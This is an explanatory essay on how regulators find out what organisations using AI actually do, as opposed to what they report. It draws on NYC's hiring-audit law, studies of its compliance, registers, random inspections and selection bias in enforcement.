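# How regulators can discover what AI deployers actually do rather than what they report

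## Why reported and actual AI use differ, and how regulators check

Banks, employers, insurers and shops use AI to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, what a customer pays and how a complaint is resolved. Regulators often learn about these systems from the organisations that run them, and what those organisations report can be wrong. Suppose a lender tells its regulator that staff review every application its AI system refuses, but in practice they select all the refusals at the end of the day and confirm them together. The lender has a written review policy and each refusal carries an employee's name, even though nobody reviewed the applications.

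### How a report comes to be wrong

The lender here is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that builds or sells the system is the *provider*. One firm can be both, as when a large bank writes its own credit model, but many deployers buy their systems, and then each firm knows only part of what a regulator needs. The provider knows what data it trained the model on and when it last released a new version. It may not know that the lender has raised the score below which the system refuses applicants, or has begun using a model meant for households on small businesses. The lender may not know that last month's update changed how the model treats people with short credit histories. Both can answer a regulator honestly and still leave it with a wrong description of the system in use.

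The false sentence in the lender's report could have come about in at least three ways, and a regulator needs different evidence for each.

One possible reason for the gap is concealment, where the managers know about the bulk confirmations and write the sentence to keep the regulator away. Asking them again more firmly will not help much. The regulator will learn more from evidence that the firm did not prepare for it and cannot easily alter, such as a test customer's experience, a former employee's account, or records that inspectors collect without notice. Bank regulators met this problem early. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo recounts in *Regulatory Monitors* (2019) that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which Congress created during the Civil War to oversee national banks, at first concentrated on the quarterly reports and monthly statements that banks sent in. Bankers learned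 to "window dress" these, so Congress required at least two surprise examinations of every national bank each year.

Surprise inspections help less when management doesn't know how staff actually use the AI system. If the compliance department wrote the review policy and trained the staff but never looked at the queue, the head of compliance will sincerely give an unannounced inspector the same wrong answer. The inspector needs evidence that management has not read, above all the *decision log*, the stored record of what the AI system received, which version ran, what it produced and what staff then did. If the log has 240 refusals confirmed within one minute (an invented figure), the policy is not working, even if head office believes it is. The inspector could probably also have learned this from the clerks who work the queue.

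Sometimes the records a regulator needs do not exist. In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a concept paper from Georgetown Law, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues observe that technology firms sometimes tell regulators they lack certain information, or choose not to study their own systems. They want agencies to have explicit power to make firms create the missing information as well as hand over what they hold. By Van Loo's account, the US Food and Drug Administration lacked that power in 1961, when its examiner Frances Kelsey kept asking the company that wanted to sell thalidomide for stronger scientific evidence. The company did not have the data, and Kelsey could only keep withholding approval, sixty days at a time, until reports of birth defects arrived from Germany.

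The remaining cause is a narrow reading of a definition. The lender may count a click as a "review". Or it may reason that a question about automated decisions doesn't apply because its system only recommends and a person decides. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, leaves employers to judge how far a tool assists or replaces human discretion. A firm can read a definition this way without anyone lying or being uninformed. To find out how the firm read it, a regulator has to get a written account of which systems the firm considered, which it left out, and why. The regulator can then compare that reasoning with the log. If staff almost never overrule the system, "recommends" understates its role. Whoever drafted the question may be partly at fault. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023), an overview from the Washington research institute, warns that vague transparency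 rules let companies pick the statistics that make them look good.

These causes overlap. For example, a manager who suspects that staff are clicking through cases without reviewing them, and decides not to check, is deliberately ignorant. Investigators can tell from the log that nobody reviewed the refusals, but not why. The reason affects the regulator's response, because a lie warrants a penalty, while an honest misreading may call for a better definition. To establish motive, investigators need internal messages, training materials and the targets by which the firm judges its staff.

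### Investigating a suspicion and monitoring as routine

A regulator might look at the lender's log because a customer's complaint led it to suspect a violation and open an investigation, or because it routinely checks lenders' logs. In *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), Van Loo calls this routine checking *regulatory monitoring*. The agency collects information that the business has to hand over, whether or not anyone suspects the business of breaking the law. Monitoring mainly consists of visits to the firm and reports that the firm sends in. Reports may be due every month, when an event such as a merger occurs, or when the agency has a question about a new technology. At the largest banks and at nuclear plants, monitors work on site all year.

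Van Loo describes the choice using two terms from political science, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Patrols cost money even when nothing is wrong. Alarms are cheap but work only if someone notices the problem, which is a serious weakness where AI systems make or shape decisions. The applicant whom our lender refused receives a letter, but she cannot tell from it whether a person read her file. Nor can she compare her treatment with that of someone else with the same income and credit score. Van Loo gives much the same reason for the routine examination of bank records by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance: customers often cannot know that a bank has harmed them.

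Monitors and enforcement lawyers also do different jobs. Van Loo defines a regulatory monitor as an official whose core power is to obtain nonpublic information from businesses regularly, outside the legal investigatory process. These officials are mostly inspectors, examiners and auditors, often trained in science, engineering or finance. In many agencies they also investigate the violations they find and settle with the firm, but lawyers handle any court case. When the CFPB was new, it sent enforcement lawyers along on its bank examinations, but stopped after relentless objections from bankers. The episode suggests a drawback of mixing the roles, since a firm that expects a lawsuit has reason to say less. But an examiner who finds something serious can still pass it to the lawyers, and much of the examiner's leverage comes from the bank knowing this.

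Agencies differ widely in how much of this routine monitoring they do. Van Loo calculated monitors as a share of all monitors and lawyers at the nineteen largest federal regulators of business. The share was 93 percent at the Comptroller's office and 54 percent at the CFPB. It was 3 percent at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy, and zero at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The EEOC did collect workforce data from large employers, but complaints from employees opened more than 99 percent of its investigations. The counts rest largely on federal employment data that Van Loo consulted in 2017, and they may not match current staffing, because presidents can enlarge or shrink monitoring more easily than they can rewrite rules. A bank that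 misreports how it uses a credit model is therefore subject to routine inspection, while an employer that misreports how it uses a hiring tool has mostly had to worry about complaints. US bank regulators can also monitor technology firms that serve banks, so their oversight extends to some of a bank's suppliers.

Van Loo's larger argument concerns the big online platforms, such as Amazon, Facebook and Google, which collect more information about people than any companies before them but have largely escaped monitoring themselves. One reason is that Congress has tended to grant monitoring powers after a disaster, and when Van Loo wrote, no disaster had prompted it to do so for platforms. Another, in Van Loo's view, is that people confuse a regulator's inspection of a company with a security agency's surveillance of the company's users. Opponents of regulation have used that confusion effectively,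 and privacy objections at one point halted the CFPB's data collection altogether. Van Loo replies that a regulator mainly needs information about the business, such as its internal policies, its code or the number of complaints that mention a given word, and can get most of it without learning any user's name. But Van Loo concedes that to find out whether an algorithm discriminates, a monitor needs some way of at least inferring the race or sex of the people the algorithm sorted.

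The law allows agencies to collect more information than their habits might suggest. The FTC's founding statute lets it gather information about the conduct and management of almost any company in commerce and require regular reports. In 1975 the agency used this power to demand cost and sales data from 450 of the largest US manufacturers. About 180 of them asked the courts to block the orders, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the programme. A later statute requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before seeking information from ten or more entities, but Van Loo points out that the FTC could question the nine most important platforms without that approval. It is unsettled whether the FTC's power extends to on-site visits, and a federal court struck down a New York City ordinance that would have required Airbnb to hand over monthly data on every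 host in the city, largely because of the burden.

The argument needs adjusting for deployers, because Van Loo had in mind a handful of very large, secretive companies that write their own software. A mid-sized employer that rents a screening tool is not hiding an algorithm, and may understand it little better than the regulator does. Routine monitoring is still useful in such cases, but more to find out what the tool does than to overcome secrecy.

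Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues for going beyond routine reports and visits to *supervision*, in which officials can obtain nonpublic information without opening an investigation and have wide discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor might read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels, offer informal guidance, or require a change in practice. Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and stresses that supervisors should watch a firm continuously and come to know it well, because periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with a fast-moving industry. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become deferential to firms that could pay them far more, or use their discretion arbitrarily.

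Both are writing about the few companies that build the most advanced models, and their case weakens as the number of firms grows. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim, where the aim outweighs the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could work. A large bank might pass that test, and many already have supervisors, but a furniture shop with a chatbot would not. The worry about time does apply to deployers. Cohen and colleagues also object to static snapshots of systems that keep changing, because a check in March shows only how a system was being used in March.

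### What a regulator can ask to see

Cohen and colleagues sort the technical information that a regulator may need into three levels, each more intrusive and more expensive than the last.

At the lightest level, the regulator tests the system from outside by sending in inputs and observing the outputs. This can show, for example, whether a lender's website offers a different rate when only the applicant's postcode changes. An agency can also largely test for discriminatory advertising on social media without seeing any code, provided the platform does not obstruct it.

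Probing can reveal that a system treats two people differently, but not how the difference arises. To find that out, the regulator needs full disclosure, which for a machine-learning system may mean the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the results of the firm's own tests and the records of models the firm trained but never used. With these, the regulator might ask whether a lender had a version that refused fewer people from poor districts, and why it chose the other one. Source code, which people often think of first, may be a distraction, since much of the system's behaviour comes from the data and the training.

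The most demanding level is full reproducibility. The firm keeps complete enough copies of the data, code and operating environment to repeat the training or regenerate the running system's exact output. A regulator could then test whether the system that refused an applicant on 3 March would refuse her again, given the same file. Cohen and colleagues would require this only where mistakes are dire, as with voting machines and power grids, and from firms with a record of deceiving a government monitor. Reproducibility takes storage, labour and computing power, and it may rule out some ways of building a system. A deployer that rents a model over the internet may be unable to comply, because the provider holds the model and can withdraw it.

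None of this would necessarily catch the lender in the example. A regulator could reproduce every refusal and still not know whether a person had reviewed them, because the false part of the report concerns the staff. Cohen and colleagues therefore ask for organisational information as well: who passes work to whom, when one team can override another, what the training materials contain, and how the firm measures job performance. If the lender grades its reviewers on cases closed per hour, an examiner has a fair idea of what to look for in the log. They also warn that auditors tend to treat a firm's internal policy as if it were compliance, and the lender's policy would mislead an auditor who did so.

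### The methods

A regulator first has to find the deployers, using registers, surveys and the notices that some laws require deployers to publish. It then chooses which firms to inspect, either by following signs of risk or by selecting at random. Only random selection gives a straightforward estimate of how common a practice is. Complaints, whistleblowers and press reports provide leads, but Brookings notes that people often cannot tell when an algorithm has treated them wrongly.

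Investigators can see what a customer sees in two ways. In *mystery shopping*, they pose as ordinary customers and record what happens. In a *paired test*, two test customers who differ in only one trait make the same request. To see what the firm has stored, investigators issue an *information order*, a legally binding demand for answers or records. The EU's AI Act, among other laws, provides for such orders. In an *examination*, they inspect the firm's files, systems and staff without needing to suspect a violation, and may follow individual cases from start to finish (*transaction testing*) instead of reading the policy.

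Firms can sometimes recognise a test and behave better while it lasts, so investigators have to disguise their tests and compare the results with records of ordinary business. Regulators also rely on what firms volunteer and on auditors whom the firms pay. These sources provide information that regulators could not have obtained by order, but they also give firms some influence over what regulators learn. A regulator's staff and budget limit how many of these checks it can carry out, and on how many firms.

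## Finding out which organisations use AI, and for what

A regulator needs a list of the organisations that use AI before it can inspect them or pick some at random. Banks are already on a list because they need a licence to operate, but that list doesn't necessarily show which of them use AI. An employer needs no licence to rank job applicants with software, and a furniture shop needs none to let a chatbot handle complaints. The list also has to show what each organisation uses AI for, because a lender that sorts its post with AI and a lender that uses it to refuse loans would both truthfully say that they use AI.

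A legal power to demand information is useful only if regulators know which companies they can use it on. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) illustrates this with a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, which would oblige developers of the most advanced AI systems to hand over code, training data and model weights when the Department of Energy asks. Whether the law covers a company depends on facts such as how much computing power it used, which officials may not know without asking the company. A developer that kept a powerful system for its own use could ignore the law for years, and officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the system.

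New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly avoids this circular problem by making large developers register with the state and renew every two years. As Kwon and Casper point out, the register will list the developers but not the systems they run internally.

The argument about frontier developers changes somewhat for ordinary deployers. People outside the firm, such as applicants rejected by a hiring tool or customers talking to a chatbot, at least encounter the system, even if they don't recognise it. But a well-informed official could name most of the frontier developers from memory, and nobody could name most of the employers in a large city that way.

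### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to get employers to identify themselves. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. A bias audit checks whether the tool selects or scores people at different rates depending on their sex and their race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

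*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, illustrates the main calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a much lower ratio complies by publishing the figure.

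The city keeps no register of employers that use these tools and does not collect the reports in one place. It relies on each employer to decide whether the law applies and, if so, to post its own report.

Employers have a lot of leeway in that decision. The law applies if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this happens when the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two employers rent the same program, the law might cover only one of them, because only one gives the score that much weight. An outsider can't see the weighting, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement.

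### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how students at Cornell University tried to find out in the autumn of 2023 which employers had complied. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most were firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers added leading internship providers and some employers they already knew had published audits. The 155 students spent up to thirty minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might.

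The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had published both. The reports were in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. Some apparent notices told applicants that the company did not use such tools.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible report might use no such tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld the results. It might have emailed its notices, which the law allows and which the students could not observe because they did not submit applications. Or it might have posted the report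 somewhere the students did not look, since they spent at most half an hour on each employer.

Some of these employers are violating the law and some are not, but they look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate what share violate the law, because they don't know how many employers it covers.

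In the study, 23 of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email from Consumer Reports said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Another had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Twenty-six replies are too few to show how often employers read the definition narrowly, but they show that some had considered the law and concluded that it did not apply to them.

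Some employers also appear to have withheld reports. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not reply to the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. An employer with ratios that low might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit that used its published figures as evidence more than it feared a fine from the city. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

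### A longer search, and what the reports contain

The students searched only a few months after enforcement began, but a later and longer search also found few reports. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 until November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents, and ended with 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the comparison is loose because some tracking software only stores applications and not every large company hires in New York.

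The team found many of the reports indirectly, because the website of an auditor that had worked for one employer often led to reports for several others. Reports were also easily lost, because employers and auditors tended to replace the old report with the new one at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but the team could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

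Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This weakens the suspicion that employers publish only flattering results. It does not directly contradict the nine low ratios among 386 in the earlier study, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 percent.

The reports contain little information about how employers use AI. In 62 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool was for, and in 86 percent they could not tell when the employer first used it. The city's rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and one audit used scores from a random number generator.

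Missing data makes the ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that the example above had another 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for every audit that included the necessary numbers. Under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent under the assumption that these applicants resembled the others demographically.

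Their main remedy for the search problem is a central repository. Employers would send each report to the enforcing agency, which would publish it with the tool's version number and date of first use, and keep the old reports. This would save a regulator most of those hundreds of hours, but it would not reveal employers that use a tool and submit no report.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the law's first two years. It examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* newsletter (2025) described the central difficulty, which was that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

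DCWP had mostly waited for complaints. It received two in the two years under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline and posing as job applicants with a grievance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

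DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The 17 are an auditor's suspicions rather than rulings, but the difference between the two reviews is large. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help judging the reports.

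The choice of companies seems to me worse than the reading of them.

It took the 32 employers from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. An employer that used a tool but published nothing could not be among them.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. It was unlikely to have such evidence, given where it had looked. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so few, to set up ways of finding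 violations beyond complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The accepted changes should improve how it handles employers it already knows about, but two of the refusals concern employers it has yet to identify.

DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

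Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of employers and vendors, which is one way to begin without any special power.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its business clients, reports that DCWP has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, but the agency still has to know which organisations to send them to. A bill before the City Council would add an AI oversight office within DCWP, with an online complaints portal. The portal might fix the misrouted calls, but it will not help applicants who never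 learn that software ranked them.

### Governments' lists of their own systems

New York City has struggled to list even its own AI systems, although it employs the people who run them and pays the suppliers. It relies on its agencies to report their own tools. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised the agencies' "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations and still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

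The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March 2026 had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase may mean that agencies are reporting more fully, or only that they are using more AI, and nobody can tell which without an independent count. The Comptroller has also criticised New York State's technology office for having no inventory of the systems that state agencies use, according to Government Technology, a trade publication.

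If agencies under one mayor do not produce a full list, a regulator should not expect thousands of private employers to volunteer one. But it can compare what they do volunteer with records that other people keep.

### Other ways to build the list

A compulsory register would remove much of the ambiguity in New York if it required an answer from every employer above a certain size, including those that use no covered tool. Failing to answer would then be a violation, and the regulator could check a "no" and penalise a false one. The form should ask about functions, for example whether any software scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person reads their files. An employer can answer that without deciding what counts as AI. The drawback is that many small firms with nothing to report would have to fill in the form.

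The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, but the duty to register falls mainly on providers. Among deployers, only public bodies have to register their use. An official could look up a hiring tool in the database and still not know which private employers use it.

A regulator that already licenses firms can survey them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) did this for *Beware the gap* (2024), a review of 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. The firms listed 624 uses of AI that were in operation or under development and could affect consumers, or about 27 per firm. A list of uses is much more helpful to an inspector than a list of firms. But ASIC chose the 23 firms, so the total is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and the figures date from December 2023, ten months before publication.

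A survey is also limited to what firms know about their own systems. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024, three-quarters said they used AI, and 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. Some of those firms will have described their systems wrongly in good faith.

Vendors' customer lists can correct some of these errors. The 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected involved only 22 vendors, so a regulator that could order customer lists from a few dozen vendors might identify far more employers than by searching careers pages. The lists would miss models that firms build for themselves, and might miss AI features inside larger packages, which customers can buy without ever switching on. A city regulator may also have no authority over a vendor based elsewhere, which was New York's position.

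Bias auditors' client lists would be even more revealing for Local Law 144. An employer that is on a list but has no audit report on its website would be an obvious one to question, since it has at least considered that its tool might be covered. Regulators would have few auditors to ask, as Gerchick and colleagues identified eleven. The lists would not reveal employers that never commissioned an audit, and some clients with no published report will have a lawful explanation.

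Procurement records show what a public agency bought, from whom and often for what purpose. The agency is less likely to forget to record a purchase there than to forget an entry in a voluntary inventory. But a contract does not show that anyone uses the product, and it may predate the AI function if the supplier added that in a later update. Free tools leave no contract. Private firms' purchasing records contain similar information, but a regulator usually sees them only after it has decided to examine the firm.

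Job advertisements are public and easy to search. A lender that advertises for an engineer to maintain a credit model has disclosed that it has one or plans to have one. Searching advertisements is much more likely to find firms that build AI systems than firms that rent them, because a shop with a rented chatbot doesn't need to hire a specialist.

Web scans have almost the opposite bias. A program can check thousands of sites for a known vendor's application form or chat window. It can repeat the check every month and keep copies, so that regulators can tell when a page has been replaced. But it can't detect a credit model that runs inside a bank, or whether an employer with a vendor's form on its site has turned on the ranking function. A scan that searches for words instead would make some of the Cornell students' mistakes and pick up companies that mention automated tools only to deny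 using them.

Each source misses different firms, so a regulator can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many firms both miss. Suppose, for illustration, that vendors name 200 employers, job advertisements identify 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The advertisements have identified 30 percent of the employers the vendors named. If they also identify 30 percent of all users, the total is about 500 (150 divided by 0.3). The two lists together contain 290 different employers, so they miss about 210.

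The estimate depends on the two sources finding firms independently, and they often don't. Soon after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues collected 19 audit reports, and other researchers later assembled a list that was largely the same. Both groups were looking for published reports, so the overlap shows at most that they had found most of those. An estimate based on it would leave out employers that published none. Vendor records and job advertisements would be a better pair, but large firms are likely to appear in both, which would make the estimate too low.

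### Use that management does not know about

None of these sources would reliably reveal a hiring manager who pastes fifty applications into a personal chatbot account and asks for the best five. The employer has signed no contract for the chatbot and published nothing about it on its website, and its head office will report, and believe, that it uses no AI in hiring. If the manager relies on the chatbot's ranking alone, the employer may still be using a tool that Local Law 144 covers.

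Employees may commonly use AI tools that their employer has not approved. In the *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools, and about half were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Microsoft sells workplace AI and has an interest in persuading employers to buy an official version. Some employers also allow staff to bring their own tools, so the 78 percent may include people who were not hiding their use. Even so, if a firm says it does not use AI, a regulator should take that answer to cover only the tools the firm has approved.

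The firm's network records may show visits to chatbot sites from work computers, but not what staff typed there, and they will not show a manager's chatbot use on a phone. Expense claims may reveal subscriptions. Asking staff directly is probably more productive, in a survey that management does not see and in which respondents are promised anonymity. The questions should be about tasks, such as how the respondent shortlisted candidates for the last vacancy, because people who would hesitate to admit using unapproved AI may still describe how they did the work.

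## Choosing whom to inspect and estimating how common a practice is

Even with a good list of organisations that use AI, a regulator can visit only a few of them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts visit fewer than one in a hundred of the millions of workplaces they are responsible for, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). A regulator should choose which firms to visit based on what it wants to know.

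A regulator that wants to catch violators should inspect the firms it expects to be breaking the rules. If it wants to know how common a violation is, perhaps to decide whether the problem needs a new rule, it has to inspect firms that are representative of the whole list, and most of those will probably have done nothing wrong. A regulator that catches many violators can easily mistake the violation rate among the firms it inspected for the rate in the industry.

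Suppose a country has 1,000 lenders, and 100 of them let software refuse applicants with no human review while telling the regulator that staff make every decision. (All figures about these lenders are invented.) The regulator wants to find out how many lenders do this.

### Why inspections prompted by complaints mislead

In a market of 1,000 lenders, 100 are offenders. Customers complain about 40 lenders, and the regulator inspects all 40 and finds 20 offenders. Inspecting 40 lenders at random would have found about four, so following complaints is a very good way to catch offenders. But it gives a very inaccurate estimate of how common offending is, because applying the 50% rate among inspected lenders to the whole market would give 500 offenders instead of 100.

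The inspectors made no mistakes. The error is *selection bias*, which arises because the cases examined differ systematically from those not examined. Here the complaints led the regulator to 20 of the 100 offenders but only 20 of the 900 honest lenders, so an offender was nine times as likely to receive a visit. The rate among inspected lenders equals the overall rate, multiplied by the share of offenders inspected and divided by the share of all lenders inspected:

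P(O | I) = P(O) × P(I | O) / P(I) = 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.04 = 0.50

O means that a lender offends, and I means that the regulator inspects it. The regulator could work backwards from 50 percent to 10 percent if it knew what share of offenders attract complaints, but it can't know that share without knowing how many offenders there are. Doubling the number of complaint-led inspections would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong figure.

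Relying on volunteers usually makes the estimate too low, because a lender with something to hide is less likely to come forward. New York City's enforcement agency had a similar problem because the 32 employers it reviewed had all already published bias audits.

Selection bias also makes it hard to tell whether inspections do any good. Many OSHA inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces may differ from uninspected ones in ways that researchers cannot observe. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that ordinary comparisons of the two groups can be highly inaccurate for this reason.

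### Random samples

The regulator can avoid selection bias by drawing lenders from the list at random. The estimated rate is the number of offenders found divided by the number of lenders inspected, so if it inspects 100 lenders and finds 10 offenders, the estimate is 10 percent.

Another draw might have turned up 7 offenders or 14. To express this uncertainty, statisticians multiply the estimated rate by the share that complied, divide by the number inspected, take the square root, and multiply by 1.96:

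margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The regulator can therefore report 10 percent, give or take about 6 points, or roughly 40 to 160 lenders. If it repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the resulting ranges would include the true rate. The formula is rough when there are few offenders. An exact calculation for 10 offenders in a sample of 100 gives a range of about 5 to 18 percent.

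The margin of error depends mainly on how many lenders the regulator inspects, and hardly at all on how many there are. A random 100 from a list of 10,000 would be almost as informative as a random 100 from a much shorter list. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number inspected, so a regulator that wants to cut it from 6 points to 3 has to inspect about 400 lenders instead of 100.

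A random sample represents only the list it was drawn from, so a lender missing from the list cannot be selected. If some of the chosen lenders stall, the regulator must not replace them with more willing ones, because the sample would then favour lenders that agree to be inspected. Suppose it inspects 90 of the 100 chosen lenders and finds 9 offenders. The other 10 might all be honest or all be offenders, so the rate in the sample is between 9 and 19 percent. The regulator should publish that range or use its powers to inspect the remaining 10.

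The regulator also has to decide whether to count lenders or applicants, because 10 percent of lenders may handle 1 percent of loan applications or 60 percent. If it wants to know how many people receive an automated refusal, it should weight each lender by its number of applicants. It may also want to give large lenders a higher chance of selection and correct for that afterwards.

Tax authorities have long used random audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall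 because third parties report most Danish income.

An authority that audited only suspicious returns could not have found this, because it would have had no reason to audit ordinary wage earners. The auditors will have missed some evasion, particularly of unrecorded cash income, so the true gap in evasion between the two kinds of income may be wider.

The Danish result suggests checking most carefully the parts of a deployer's report that no outside party records. If a provider bills a lender for each application its system scores, the invoices give the regulator a second source for the number of applications. But nobody outside the lender records whether staff read the files before confirming a refusal. I expect more false statements about this review than about the number of applications, although nobody has run the Danish experiment on AI deployers.

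### Risk scores

Random inspections are inefficient for catching violators, since 90 of the 100 visits in the example find no violation. Many regulators therefore rank firms by a *risk score*, which predicts how likely each firm is to have a violation, and inspect the firms at the top. The score often comes from a statistical model trained on past inspection results, and it can repeat the regulator's past choices about where to inspect.

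Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 lenders operate online and 500 through branches, and that 50 in each group break the rules. Online customers complain more, so the regulator has inspected 80 online lenders and 20 branch lenders. It found 8 offenders online and 2 in branches. Software that ranks lenders by the number of past findings in their group will rate online lenders four times as risky as branch lenders. The regulator follows the ranking and sends 80 of its next 100 inspections to online lenders. It again finds about 8 offenders online and 2 in branches, and wrongly concludes that the ranking is accurate.

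Dividing the findings by the number of inspections would fix this mistake, since the rate is 10 percent in both groups. But division doesn't help if the regulator inspected only branch lenders that already looked suspicious, and it is impossible for a kind of lender that nobody has inspected. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The regulator has findings only for the firms it selected, so its data cannot show what it would have found at the others.

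*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), using data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against other records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

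Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random, for research, which let Elzayn and colleagues test whether Black claimants underreported more tax. These research audits made up about 2 percent of audited returns for 2014, but the team had nearly 72,000 of them from several years and could use them to simulate the results of choosing returns in other ways.

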